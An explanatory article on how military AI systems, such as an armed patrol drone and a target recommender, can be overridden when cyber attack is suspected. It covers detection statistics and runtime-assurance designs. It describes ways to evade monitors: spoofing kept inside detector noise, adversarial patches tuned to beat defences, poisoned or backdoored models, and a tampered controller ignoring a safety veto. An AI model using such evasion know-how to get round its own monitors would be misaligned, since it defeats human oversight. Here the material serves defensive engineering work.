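# Human and Machine Override of Military AI Under Suspected Cyber Attack

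## What an override is and what cyber disruption does to military AI

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to fly drones, shoot down incoming missiles, identify objects in video and recommend what to strike. These systems depend on sensors, software and radio links, and an enemy can interfere with any of them. An override is a procedure that stops, restricts or replaces what an AI system is doing, regardless of what the AI would do next. Designers define the procedure before deployment, and either a human controller or the system itself can start it. The event or command that starts an override is called the trigger.

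Weapons that might need an override are already common. In 2017, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute found 154 weapon systems with autonomy in some part of targeting, according to *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a report by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Of these, 49 could select and attack targets without human intervention, and almost all such weapons had a supervisor who could divert or deactivate them. Overrides are also familiar in civilian engineering. The ICRC notes that dangerous autonomous machines generally have a human override, which it describes as a "big red button". The EU's AI Act calls for a stop button or similar procedure that brings a high-risk system to "a halt in a safe state". *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) adopts this clause in its model of human control over weapons.

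An override differs from ordinary control, which goes through the AI. An operator who sends a drone a new patrol route relies on the drone's software to accept the route and fly it. An override has to work even when that software is wrong or an attacker controls it.

Cyber defence and overrides have nearly opposite aims. *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity*, a 2018 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), calls a system survivable if it keeps its critical capabilities under threat. Encryption and spare radio links serve that end. An override deliberately gives up capabilities because nobody can be sure any longer who controls them. It also differs from a self-destruct charge, which stops a compromised drone by destroying it. An override leaves a machine that technicians can inspect and return to service, which matters a good deal if the alarm was false.

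All this presumes that defence will sometimes fail, which seems a safe assumption. When governments met in 2017 to discuss autonomous weapons, the chair asked whether such machines could be made foolproof against hacking. In *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2017), a paper for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Vignard reported that industry experts' answer appeared to be a clear no. Her larger complaint was that diplomats discussed autonomous weapons and cyber operations in separate forums, with virtually no experts in common, even though software makes the weapons autonomous.

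### A patrol drone and a target recommender

Suppose an army flies an armed patrol drone over a square of desert 10 kilometres on a side. The drone and its numbers are invented. It cruises at 25 metres per second. It finds its position by satellite navigation and by inertial navigation, which adds up the drone's own measured movements and needs no outside signal. The inertial estimate drifts by 20 metres a minute. A camera feeds an AI recogniser that labels vehicles and gives each label a confidence score. A radio link carries video down and orders up. It also carries a heartbeat, an authenticated message sent once a second to show that the link to the controller still works.

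When the recogniser's confidence is high enough, the drone announces a target, waits 15 seconds, and fires unless the operator cancels. That makes it an operator-supervised system, one that can select and engage targets itself while a human watches and can stop it. It also creates a risk, because on this rule alone a dead radio link has the same effect as an operator who agrees.

The second system runs in a headquarters and recommends targets, but never fires a weapon. It combines drone video, radar tracks and intelligence reports into a ranked list, producing 200 recommendations a day (also an invented figure), or about one every seven minutes. Officers approve or reject each one. Vignard calls this kind of system "autonomy at rest", as opposed to "autonomy in motion", and warns that an attacker could manipulate it in the same ways.

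One real counterpart is the Pentagon's Project Maven, which began in 2017 to find objects in drone footage because there was too much for analysts to watch. In a 2026 policy paper, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation cited press reports that Maven included Anthropic's Claude model during the war with Iran. The group added that it remains unclear whether analysts have the capacity to assess the system's recommendations.

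### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on autonomous weapons classify them by the human's role. With a human *in* the loop, the system stops and waits for approval. With a human *on* the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With the human *out* of the loop, nobody can observe and correct it in time. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) treats "in" as roughly what the Pentagon calls semi-autonomous and "on" as closest to its operator-supervised class. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines that class by the operator's ability to end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. The patrol drone is an "on" system and the recommender is an "in" system. The boundaries between these categories are blurry, and *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) finds no universally accepted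 test for a fully autonomous weapon.

These labels describe how a system works under normal conditions. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition (a drone that circles and then dives on its target), could keep pursuing a selected target after losing their data link. The Turkish maker of the Kargu-2 says a human operator performs its strikes. Yet a 2021 UN report described its possible use in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters with no data connection to an operator. Some analysts concluded that it had been fully autonomous there, which the maker disputes. Whatever happened in Libya, if a weapon can carry on without a data link, cutting the link leaves the human on the loop unable to intervene, even though nobody on the weapon's own side chose that.

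More may soon depend on human supervision of military AI. The US military's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, anticipates a shift from humans initiating actions to AI initiating them while humans monitor, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* (2026), a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

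The ICRC says a supervisor needs awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a means of doing so, such as a permanent communication link. The time available can be too short even without a cyber attack. When a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a friendly Tornado jet during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the operator had less than ten seconds, as Americans for Responsible Innovation recount. The Army then kept launchers on standby so that firing would require a deliberate human step. In a second friendly-fire shootdown, the tactical director ordered launchers to ready status, intending only to prepare them, but the system engaged automatically. The director either did not know this would happen or forgot under pressure.

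A cyber attack can take away operators' means of intervening, through jamming, or their awareness, if the attacker is inside the control station. GAO found that in US tests between 2012 and 2017, one test team took control of the operators' terminals, watched their screens in real time and could manipulate the system. Another made a message pop up telling users to insert two quarters to continue. That message was harmless, but a serious intruder would leave the screen looking normal, so operators can't trust an on-screen stop button if an attacker may control the screen. The tested weapons were still in development and their makers had a chance to fix the flaws, so the results do not describe the weapons in service now.

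Operators also become worse at recognizing abnormal behavior. Vignard points out that machine-learning systems sometimes make good moves that no human would expect. An operator who is used to such surprises can no longer rely on unexpected behavior as a sign that a drone has been hijacked.

### Kinds of interference

Interference means deliberate outside action on a system's signals, data, software or communications. The Pentagon's directive classes it as a "failure", along with ordinary malfunctions and human error. This grouping makes sense for an override because in the first seconds nobody may know which of these has occurred. The table shows how each kind would look with the patrol drone.

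| Interference | What the operator sees | What the onboard computer registers |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Frozen video, then a "link lost" notice | Missing heartbeats, perhaps no satellite position |
| Spoofed navigation or sensor data | A normal map with the drone inside its area | A plausible position that may part from the inertial estimate |
| Inputs made to fool the recogniser | An ordinary scene with a wrong label on it | A target with a high confidence score |
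| Stolen or forged commands | A drone doing something nobody at the console ordered | An order that passes every check |
| Tampered software or model files | Nothing odd until the drone acts | Normal self-tests, if the tampering covers those too |
| A compromised supplier | Nothing odd, from the first day | The only behaviour it has ever had |

**Jamming** drowns out a radio signal so that the receiver cannot pick it up. It is the easiest kind of disruption to notice, since the operator and the drone both lose a signal at once, but a hill or a broken antenna can cause the same loss. Other sensors can be disrupted in similar ways. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational-testing office, reported in 2025 that test staff could imitate an enemy's use of lasers to degrade the lidar (laser range-finding) on an Army driverless transport vehicle. Jamming is harder to notice when it cuts off the sensors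 that feed the headquarters recommender, because the recommender's list just gets shorter and a tired officer may assume the sector is quiet.

**Spoofing** means sending false signals or data that the system accepts as real. A spoofed drone can be three kilometres outside its square while the operator's map shows it in the middle, because the map uses the drone's own reported position. Neither the operator nor the satellite receiver detects an error. The only sign of one is a mismatch with the drone's inertial position estimate, which drifts even without an attack.

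Inputs designed to fool a recognition system make the AI misclassify what it sees without interfering with the signal. In one demonstration, pieces of tape on a stop sign made an image-recognition system confidently classify it as a speed limit sign. Americans for Responsible Innovation conclude that humans must stay in or on the loop because they can recognise such attacks when algorithms cannot, but this is only partly right. As Vignard explains, attackers try to change the input so little that a human observer notices nothing. A person looking at the raw video would still see a stop sign, and so could catch the wrong label without noticing the tampering. An officer reading the recommender's list sees only the label and cannot check it against the video.

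An attacker who uses stolen or forged commands impersonates the controller. The drone's computer has no basis for rejecting an order with valid credentials, so the operator is more likely to notice the attack, unless the attacker has also taken over the display.

In **tampering**, an attacker may alter the software or poison the data from which a recogniser learns, so that it consistently mistakes, say, a class of civilian vehicle for a military one. The recogniser then works exactly as trained, and neither it nor the operator can detect the corruption in real time. A compromised supplier can do this before the army takes delivery. Vignard notes that commercial parts can contain deliberate backdoors as well as accidental errors, and that militaries often add security to civilian technology after the fact. Every weapon of the same class may also share a software flaw, so replacing a suspect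 drone with another of that class achieves little. Such flaws can also persist undetected, as the "Heartbleed" bug did for nearly two and a half years in many of the world's computers.

### From detection to return

An override has four steps: detect the interference, decide whether to act, switch to a fallback state, and return to service. A fallback state is a restricted behaviour, such as holding fire or flying home.

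Suppose someone jams both the drone's link and its satellite navigation. After its computer counts three missing heartbeats, the drone follows a stored rule and holds fire, so it does not treat silence as consent. After a minute with no contact, it turns for a landing strip 7 kilometres away, steering by inertial navigation alone. The flight takes just under five minutes, so the drone arrives with a position error of a little over 100 metres. Technicians check it before it flies again.

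At the headquarters, the same steps involve more people and paperwork. An analyst notices that the AI's target list is filling up with one type of building. The duty officer withdraws the list, and the staff go back to choosing targets by hand until engineers trace the bad data. If the corruption began two hours earlier, about 17 recommendations have already gone out, and somebody has to track down the ones that officers approved.

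The Pentagon's developmental-testing office, DTE&A, uses a similar sequence. It wants a system to report a cyber event to a responsible entity, let that entity mitigate the problem both during and after the mission, and recover. The entity "may be a non-person entity", which would allow software to make the decision.

The steps need to be fixed in advance partly because nobody can draft a procedure in the ten seconds the Patriot crew had. Communications may also be lost. If a security flaw is found in a weapon that is already loitering with poor contact, Vignard asks, could anyone patch it remotely, recall it, or at least start a fail-safe shutdown? Each of those options works only if designers built it in beforehand. Engineers also cannot test a fallback that does not exist yet. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that international humanitarian law requires a legality review of each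 new weapon before its use. Autonomous systems may act out of contact and faster than a commander can intervene, and reviewers can examine a drone's response to a lost link only if it is written down beforehand rather than improvised by a crew.

One drawback of fixing the steps is that it makes the system predictable. Vignard describes "behavioral hacking", in which an enemy exploits predictable behaviour to trick a system into acting a certain way. If the drone always flies home after a minute without contact, anyone who wants to cross the desert can jam its link for a minute to send it away. Keeping the rule secret helps only until the enemy has jammed one drone and watched where it went.

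An override can also do harm in situations that nobody foresaw. The ICRC warns that even an immediate stop can be harmful, as when a self-driving car halts at speed on a busy highway, and an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air at all. The patrol drone's otherwise sensible return rule becomes dangerous if the same attack puts the landing strip's air defences on alert. The drone then approaches with a dead radio, 100 metres off its expected path, and the gunners have no way to query its identity.

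## How a system detects interference

A drone can fly home under its stored rule only if its computer first detects that something is wrong. The computer looks for departures from what it expects, such as a late message, a changed file or an unexpected position, because it can't measure an attack directly. These signs can also have innocent causes, and every check misses some attacks.

### Messages and software

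Missing heartbeats are the simplest sign of interference, but both jamming and ordinary radio loss cause them. Suppose one in 20 of the patrol drone's heartbeats goes missing by chance. If the losses were independent, three in a row would occur about once every two hours and twenty minutes. In practice, losses come in bursts, because a drone behind a ridge loses every message until it comes out. Waiting for ten missing heartbeats would almost eliminate false alarms from chance runs, but it would do little to prevent those caused by ridges and would take seven seconds longer. A steady heartbeat proves only that the link works. It continues as normal if an attacker spoofs the drone's position, alters its model files or takes over the operator's console.

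Message authentication tests where an order came from. The controller and the drone share a secret key. The controller uses the key to compute a short tag from each message and a running counter, and the drone repeats the computation. If the tags differ, someone altered the message or wrote it without the key. If the tag is right but the counter is old, the drone is receiving a recording of an earlier message. Forging a tag without the key is practically impossible, so a run of well-formed orders with bad tags is about the most direct evidence of an attack that a drone can get, but a technician may also have loaded the wrong key. The check can't detect an attacker who has stolen the right key, and it covers only signals that carry tags.

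Software integrity checks look for tampering. The maker computes and signs a fingerprint of each approved file, which is a short number that changes if any part of the file changes. At start-up, a protected chip checks the first program against its signed fingerprint, that program checks the next one, and so on up to the recogniser's model file. In a stricter version, called remote attestation, the ground station requests fresh fingerprints signed by the chip, so that compromised software can't simply report that nothing has changed.

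False alarms from this check are rare and mostly result from clerical errors, as when someone installs a legitimate update without registering its fingerprint. The attacks it misses are a more serious problem. An attack on a program already running in memory can leave the stored file unchanged, so its fingerprint still matches. The check also cannot detect a supplier's backdoor or poisoned training data that got in before approval, because the approved fingerprint was taken from the corrupt file.

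### Disagreement between sensors

Civilian satellite-navigation signals carry no authentication, so a receiver needs another way to tell whether they are genuine. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (Park and Yoo, 2026) describes a field demonstration, published in 2014, in which Kerns and colleagues used false GPS signals to capture and steer an unmanned aircraft. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) reports that spoofing has also disrupted US Customs and Border Protection drone missions near the Mexican border.

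The usual defence is to compare the satellite position with a second estimate, which the patrol drone gets from its inertial navigation. *Artificial Intelligence, Drones and Cyber Warfare*, by Wilson and Donnelly, describes drones that also get a third estimate by matching camera images to landmarks and terrain.

The comparison works as follows. Every second, the computer takes the drone's last estimated position, adds the movement that the inertial sensors measured, and so predicts the next satellite fix. The residual, r, is the measurement minus the prediction. Here it consists of two numbers, one for the east-west error and one for north-south. Some error is normal, so the computer converts the residual into a score:

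g = rᵀS⁻¹r

S is the expected covariance of r, a small table of how widely each error normally varies and whether the two vary together. If both errors have a standard deviation of 5 metres and do not vary together, the formula reduces to g = (east/5)² + (north/5)². A residual of 10 metres east and 5 north then scores 5, and one of 15 metres east and 5 north scores 10.

The alarm sounds when g exceeds a threshold. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (Murguia and Ruths, 2017) shows how to choose that threshold. If the errors follow a bell curve and there is no attack, g has a chi-squared distribution, a standard curve whose shape depends only on the number of measurements. For two measurements, a threshold of 9.21 gives a 1% chance of a false alarm per test, or about 36 false alarms an hour at one test a second. Reducing that to one an hour requires a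 threshold of about 16.4, which in this example means tolerating errors of 20 metres instead of 15.

This test looks at one reading at a time, so it wastes evidence. A residual of 10 metres means little once, but a good deal if it keeps recurring in the same direction. The cumulative-sum test (CUSUM) adds up small deviations by keeping a running total, C:

C = max(0, previous C + g − b)

Each second the computer adds the new score, g, to a running total and subtracts a fixed allowance, b. The total never falls below zero, and the alarm sounds when it passes a threshold. Without an attack g averages 2, the number of measurements, so b has to be larger than 2 or the total will eventually rise enough to set off the alarm, however high the threshold. With b at 3, the total tends to fall by one a second in normal flight. If a spoofer holds the residual 10 metres off, the average score rises to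 6 and the total climbs by about three a second. The table gives approximate results for this example, assuming that the errors in one second are independent of those in the next.

| Alarm threshold for C | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect the 10-metre shift |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 minutes | 4 seconds |
| 20 | 1 hour | 7 seconds |
| 30 | 19 hours | 11 seconds |

Each step down the table adds a few seconds of delay and makes false alarms many times rarer. The single-reading test, set to the same rate of one false alarm an hour, would take about half a minute on average to detect this shift.

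Real errors don't fit a bell curve neatly. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-based Detection of GPS Spoofing Attack for Quadrotors*, tested detectors on two models of a four-rotor drone with noise that didn't follow a bell curve. The cumulative-sum test caught only 58–76% of the attacked readings. A neural network that used the same residuals caught 93–97%, and 89–92% of its alarms were correct, though the share of correct alarms depends on how common attacks were in the test data. The results include neither a false-alarm rate per hour of flight nor a detection delay, and a designer would need both before letting the network stop a weapon.

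### Deception that stays inside the noise

Both tests have to tolerate ordinary noise, so an attacker can avoid detection by staying within that tolerance. Murguia and Ruths worked out how much damage this allows in the worst case, where the attacker knows the whole system, sees every sensor reading, and replaces the readings without ever triggering an alarm.

The limit on the lasting error that such an attacker can cause grows with the square root of the threshold under the single-reading test, and with the square root of the allowance b under the cumulative test. The cumulative test's alarm threshold does not affect this limit, because the attacker can use up that margin only once and its effect then fades. With two measurements and b close to 2, the limit under the single-reading test is 2.1 times as large as under the cumulative test at a 1% false-alarm rate, and 1.5 times as large at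 a 10% rate. (The paper's text puts the ratio at two or more between these rates, but its formula gives 1.5 at 10%.) The cumulative test's advantage also depends on tuning. In the paper's simulation of a chemical reactor, with b set at twice its minimum, the ratio was only 1.28.

These limits exist only for systems whose errors die away by themselves, as they do in that reactor. If false fixes have drawn a drone 100 metres east, nothing in its physics brings it back, so the error remains. Khazraei and colleagues proved that a stealthy GPS attack can make a single vehicle deviate without limit, a result that Park and Yoo cite as a starting point for their own work.

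Park and Yoo simulated eight drones running real autopilot software and shifted all their satellite-derived positions together by 20 centimetres a second. The drones ended up about 10 metres off course, but the autopilot's built-in alarms did not sound on any drone in 20 runs. A separate monitor, which smoothed each drone's residuals over time, flagged all 20 attacked runs at every speed from 2 to 20 centimetres a second. It also raised a false alarm in one of ten clean flights, twice its target rate, though ten flights are too few to estimate the rate precisely. In a further set of runs, the monitor caught all ten attacks at 1 centimetre a second but only one in ten at half that speed.

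A better reference would help, as long as it is steady. When Park and Yoo compared satellite positions with an independent reference that itself drifted, the slowest attack they could reliably detect was 1.3 centimetres a second plus about 2.7 times the reference's drift. The alarm has to tolerate the drift, and in the worst case the drift runs in the same direction as the attack and hides part of it. The patrol drone's inertial estimate drifts by 33 centimetres a second. If the same relationship held at that scale, which is an extrapolation, a spoofer could draw the drone along at 0.9 metres a second without setting off the alarm, taking it from the centre of its square to the edge in about an hour and a half.

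Researchers have proposed ways to reduce, though not eliminate, the damage an attacker can do without crossing the detection threshold. *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (2021) suggests changing the threshold at random, so that an attacker can't rely on a fixed margin. *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2020) adds a check on whether the residuals still look random, since residuals pushed steadily in one direction do not. An attacker who knows about this second check can still push the residual to the limit as often as possible and offset this with small errors of the opposite sign.

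### Unusual inputs to and outputs from the AI model

As the taped stop sign showed, a recogniser can assign high confidence to a wrong label, so designers look for other signs of tampering. Software can measure how much an image differs from anything in the training data, or check whether a label flickers from frame to frame or whether the infrared and ordinary cameras agree. These checks can catch crude tampering, but they also respond to dust, snow and vehicles that were not in the training data. They miss inputs that an attacker has tuned to pass the checks as well.

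The choice of attacker matters a great deal when testing a defence. *ARMOR* (2026) studies printed patches on car roofs that make an aerial camera's detection software miss the car. It tests each defence twice, once against attackers who know nothing about it and once against attackers who design the patch to beat it. Only the second test shows how well a defence would work after the enemy has captured a drone and studied it.

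The largest comparison here is *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), which tested 11 defences against 13 kinds of patch attack on 94,000 images. It concludes that accuracy in finding patches is a bad way to compare defences, and instead scores them on how well the recogniser still works and how often the attack succeeds. Those measures suit a system that has to keep running. An override stops the system rather than repairing the image, so its designer needs to know how often the check flags tampered images and how often it flags clean ones.

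A detector can also monitor the AI's own estimate of how well its task is going. In *Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing*, Panda and Guo (2025) trained a simulated drone by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. The drone's software included a "critic", a network that estimates how well the rest of the flight will go. On normal flights, the critic's estimates settled towards zero as the drone neared its goal. After a gradual spoofing attack began, they stayed low. At each step, the detector computed the probability that the pattern of estimates had just changed.

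Across 20 test flights, the method's accuracy was close to perfect. A simple signal threshold and a test related to the cumulative-sum test often missed the attack, while a learned detector raised more false alarms. Panda and Guo do not report an average delay. The method may also miss some attacks because the critic receives the same false position as the rest of the software. A spoofer who makes the flight appear to go well might not disturb the critic's estimates at all.

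The obvious check on the headquarters recommender is to monitor the mix of targets it recommends. If one type of building normally makes up a tenth of the list, officers would expect to see it once or twice among the 17 recommendations of a two-hour period. Six or more would appear by chance in about one of every 214 such periods, or once every 18 days, so an alarm set at six would rarely sound by chance. This calculation assumes that the mix of real targets stays the same. If the enemy moves its supplies into warehouses, the recommender should list more warehouses, and the alarm will sound even though the system is working correctly. The alarm would also miss an attacker who added only one false building a day.

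### Warnings from other units

A drone that detects jamming can warn nearby drones before they fly into it. The warning needs authentication like any other message, since the enemy could otherwise forge it. A jammer may also block the warning. Because the warning can be wrong, a designer may require matching reports from several units.

Drones flying in formation can measure the distances between themselves by radio and compare these with their reported positions. If one drone reports a false position, the measured distances won't match it. This method is weak against an attack that shifts every reported position by the same amount, because the distances between the positions stay correct. When Park and Yoo tested a published detector of this kind on such attacks, it flagged one run in 60, which is below its permitted false-alarm rate of 5%.

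A few months later, the same two researchers found a way around this in *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax* (Park and Yoo, 2026). They start from the fact that real satellites are about 20,000 kilometres away, so signals from them reach a formation as an almost perfectly flat front. Signals from a false transmitter five kilometres away arrive as a slightly curved front. Across a formation 90 metres wide, the curve amounts to 20–40 centimetres. Changing the timing of the false signal delays it equally for every drone, so it cannot flatten the curve.

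The researchers simulated 16 drones that pooled their raw signal measurements in ten-second windows. They set the alarm to sound falsely in about one window in 500, or once every 85 minutes. In straight flight the drones detected 13–60% of attacked windows, depending on where the satellites were. When the whole formation turned and had very precise receivers, they detected every one. An existing check based on positions alone caught at most 5%. Moving the false position slowly did not help the attacker much, because the curve depends on the transmitter's distance rather than on how far the drones have moved. In a test that allowed about one false alarm an hour, the false position drifted away at one metre a second, and the drones caught at least 96% of attacks within a minute. In the best case the alarm came after 1.5 seconds.

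These results depend on the simulation's noise model, which at first treated each second's error as independent of the last. When Park and Yoo let errors persist for two seconds or more, as they may in real receivers, false alarms rose to between 88% and 100% of windows. Correcting for the persistence reduced the false alarms, but detection in straight flight then fell to 12% or less. The test still detected all spoofing when the formation turned and had precise receivers, so a formation that suspects spoofing could turn to check. The test has not yet been run on real receivers, and it does not work for a patrol drone that flies alone.

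### Why an accident can look like an attack

A large residual shows that two estimates disagree, but not which one is wrong or why. If one of the patrol drone's gyroscopes is failing, the inertial estimate drifts away from an accurate satellite fix, and the score climbs just as it would under spoofing. A computer that assumed an attack would then discard the satellite fix and steer by the faulty inertial estimate. Spotorno, Fröhlich and Campos (2026), in *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale*, note that in machines generally, sensor faults, outside disturbances and model errors can all produce the same residual. They add that a threshold fitted to past data does not guarantee a false-alarm rate, because conditions in use may differ from those in which engineers set it.

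Weather and friendly jamming can also be mistaken for an attack. Disturbances in the upper atmosphere can shift the positions that all satellite navigation receivers in an area calculate by several metres, much as a slow attack on a whole formation would. Heavy rain can weaken some radio links. The army's own jammers, switched on to stop enemy drones, cut a friendly drone's link exactly as enemy jammers would. Headquarters could check whether a friendly jammer was transmitting at the time, but the drone cannot get that information while its link is down.

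Using more varied sensors helps distinguish these cases. In simulations by Park and Yoo, a fault shared by all the reference sensors looked identical to an attack on the satellite signal, but adding one reference of a different kind made it possible to tell them apart in all 40 trials. Duration also helps, since spoofing usually outlasts a gust. Spotorno and colleagues therefore suggest considering a residual's size and duration together with the software's uncertainty about current conditions. But the patrol drone fires 15 seconds after it announces a target, so it cannot wait half a minute to see whether a residual disappears.

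## Overrides the system triggers itself

The patrol drone fires 15 seconds after it announces a target, and its operator may be out of contact that whole time. Some overrides therefore have to start without a human. One kind monitors the machine's movement and takes control when the machine is about to break a limit, such as the edge of its patrol area. Another uses a timer and starts when the machine has received no signal from its controller for a set time.

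Monitoring a machine's motion avoids much of the difficulty of detecting interference, because the monitor does not have to identify why the machine is moving wrongly. A drone about to leave its assigned square must turn back whether the cause is a hijacker, a software bug or a strong wind.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

Engineers call this design runtime assurance. A simple monitor watches a complex controller and gives control to a simpler, verified one when the machine nears danger. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered to try out new controllers on equipment where a mistake could be dangerous. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes its three parts. The high-performance controller does the job well, but nobody can prove that it is safe. In the drone,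 this is the AI that plans the route. The safety controller does something simple, such as braking or turning back, and engineers can prove how it will behave. The decision module checks the machine's state at regular intervals and chooses which controller is in charge.

The machine's safety then no longer depends on the AI, provided that the AI can't interfere with the other two parts. Nesti and colleagues ran the neural network in one walled-off section of a chip and the sensors, motors and safety functions in another. An intruder who takes over the AI's section should not be able to reach the safety section. In tests on a balancing pendulum and a small rover, the design caught the AI's mistakes, but the researchers did not test it against an intruder.

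The decision module has to switch while the safety controller can still cope. A state is the machine's position, speed and heading at one moment. Call it recoverable if the safety controller, starting from there, can bring the machine to safety without breaking a limit. The rule is to keep the high-performance controller only if every state that the machine could reach before the next check is recoverable:

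Reach(x, T) ⊆ R

Here x is the current state, T is the time until the next check, Reach(x, T) is the set of states the machine could reach in that time, and R is the set of recoverable states. If any reachable state lies outside R, the safety controller takes over immediately, because the next check might come too late.

Working out R, the set of recoverable states, is the hard part. One method is to simulate the safety manoeuvre at every check. The current state is recoverable if the simulated aircraft stays within its limits throughout and ends in a state known to be safe, such as level flight. Another method is to compute R in advance and have the machine look up whether the current state is in it. This is faster but limits the system to the conditions its designers considered.

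### When to switch

Suppose a four-rotor drone, which can brake to a hover, is flying straight at a boundary it must not cross. Its speed is v, its braking is a, and its decision module checks every T seconds. The safety controller has to take over when the distance to the boundary, d, satisfies

d ≤ vT + v²/(2a)

The first term is how far the drone flies before the next check, and the second is its braking distance. At 20 metres per second, with braking of 4 metres per second squared and a check every half-second, these are 10 and 50 metres, so the system switches 60 metres from the line. A drone 61 metres away can wait, since it will be 51 metres away at the next check and can stop with a metre to spare. If it waited at 59 metres, it would cross the line by a metre.

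This calculation assumes that the drone keeps a constant speed until the switch, but a hijacked controller could speed it up. If the drone accelerates at 4 metres per second squared during that last half-second, it covers 10.5 metres, reaches 22 metres per second and needs another 60.5 metres to stop. The switch would then have to come at 71 metres. A designer who expects attackers should therefore use the highest speed the drone could reach by the next check.

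The patrol drone can't hover, so its safety manoeuvre is a turn. If it can accelerate sideways at the same 4 metres per second squared, its turning circle at 25 metres per second has a radius of v²/a, or 156 metres. Adding the 12.5 metres it flies between checks puts the switch at about 169 metres.

Spoofing makes all these distances unreliable. If false signals could shift the four-rotor drone's estimated position by 30 metres, a drone that computes a distance of 90 metres may be only 60 metres away, so the system must switch at 90 metres. The larger margin hardly matters in a 10-kilometre square, but in a 200-metre-wide corridor between two villages, a 90-metre margin on each side would leave only 20 metres to fly in.

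The margin also works only if the position error stays below 30 metres. By the earlier extrapolation, a spoofer could pull the patrol drone off course at 0.9 metres a second without setting off an alarm, and would use up the margin in about 33 seconds. The safety controller can't correct the error if it steers by the same false position. *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of ways to make physical machines resilient, concludes that Simplex does not address sensor spoofing or timing faults. The boundary check needs a position source that the spoofer can't falsify, such as landmarks seen by a camera.

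### Tests against faults

Most recent work on Simplex aims to make it interfere less. A safety controller that brakes whenever there is any doubt about safety is safe, but the vehicle stops too often to be much use, and its owners will be tempted to turn the controller off.

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) examines a driverless car whose safety layer brakes for obstacles that the AI has missed. The older design has no lane information, so it also brakes for a car parked in the next lane. The new design lets the safety layer use the AI's estimate of the lane markings. Runtime assurance normally forbids this because the AI is the component under suspicion. The paper proves that it is harmless if a fault in obstacle detection cannot spread to lane detection, or the other way round.

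In the simulations, the AI alone hit an obstacle in its lane in every run, while the older design and the new one always stopped in time. With the obstacle in the next lane, the older design completed one run in ten and the new one seven in ten. In a separate simulator, the safety layer sent the AI information about the obstacle so that it could plan a path around it, and 29 of 39 runs reached the end of the route.

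Bansal and colleagues injected faults without simulating an attacker, and assumed that every sensor worked and that obstacles stood still. Their independence condition seems easy to violate in a war, because an intruder inside the AI software could corrupt its lane and obstacle data together. According to their analysis, the risk would then be at least as high as under the older design.

Another way to reduce needless switching is to use several safety controllers, each able to recover from different situations. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, built this "multi-candidate" Simplex for a delivery robot that had to stay within a metre of its path. They computed each safety controller's recoverable states beforehand, which took about 100 minutes per controller on a laptop. The high-performance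 controller could stay in control as long as at least one safety controller could recover the robot. To test the design, they made the high-performance controller steer the wrong way.

In 4,000 simulated runs that used the same equations as the proof, the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres. With the same look-ahead of a twentieth of a second, the real robot ended up as much as 11.4 metres off its path, because the equations left out factors such as wheel slip and slow motors. Looking half a second ahead fixed the problem when the robot had one safety controller, but when it could switch between two, it still broke the limit in three of 43 interventions. With a look-ahead of three-quarters of a second, it stayed within 0.7 metres in every test. The proof was correct about the equations, but the engineers found the margin the real robot needed by testing. The same caution applies to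 the 60 metres in the braking example.

Runtime assurance has also flown on a fighter. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, installed their system on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses for experiments. It does not switch abruptly. It mixes the pilot's command with the safety manoeuvre:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × safety manoeuvre

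When the aircraft is far from any limit, λ is 0 and the pilot has full control. λ rises towards 1 as the aircraft approaches a limit. In 14 test scenarios over five flights, the pilot deliberately tried to exceed limits on g-force and altitude and to cross a virtual fence, and the system kept the aircraft within every limit. Jäger and colleagues object that mixing is harder to verify than switching, because opposing commands can cancel out and leave the aircraft following neither.

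A pilot trying to exceed the limits is a fair stand-in for a hijacked controller, because in both cases the monitor receives a stream of bad commands. The flights did not test false sensor readings, which an attacker could also introduce.

### Tests against attackers

In *Guarded Swarms in the Loop*, Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues (2026) attacked their own system. They simulated two drones and a ground vehicle guarding a stretch of coast against an intruding drone. Real autopilot software controlled the vehicles, and each vehicle had a safety board that read its own sensors and could veto any command.

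In one attack, a tampered control program flew a drone at a building and ignored the board's veto. The drone hit the building at about 5 metres per second in all ten runs where the board relied on that program to carry out the veto. In ten other runs, a separate gate between the program and the autopilot enforced the veto, and the drone stopped about 6 metres short each time. The set-ups were otherwise identical. The researchers had set the veto at 10 metres because a drone at that speed needs about 4 metres to stop, so the board's default of 1.5 metres would have been too short.

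The board gave no protection against forged evidence. When the researchers fed in false radar, radio and camera reports of a drone that did not exist, the software confirmed the threat every time. Whether a drone then took off to intercept it depended entirely on the human supervisor's approval. Flying to intercept a nonexistent drone breaks no physical limit, so a monitor that checks distances and tilt angles would not stop it.

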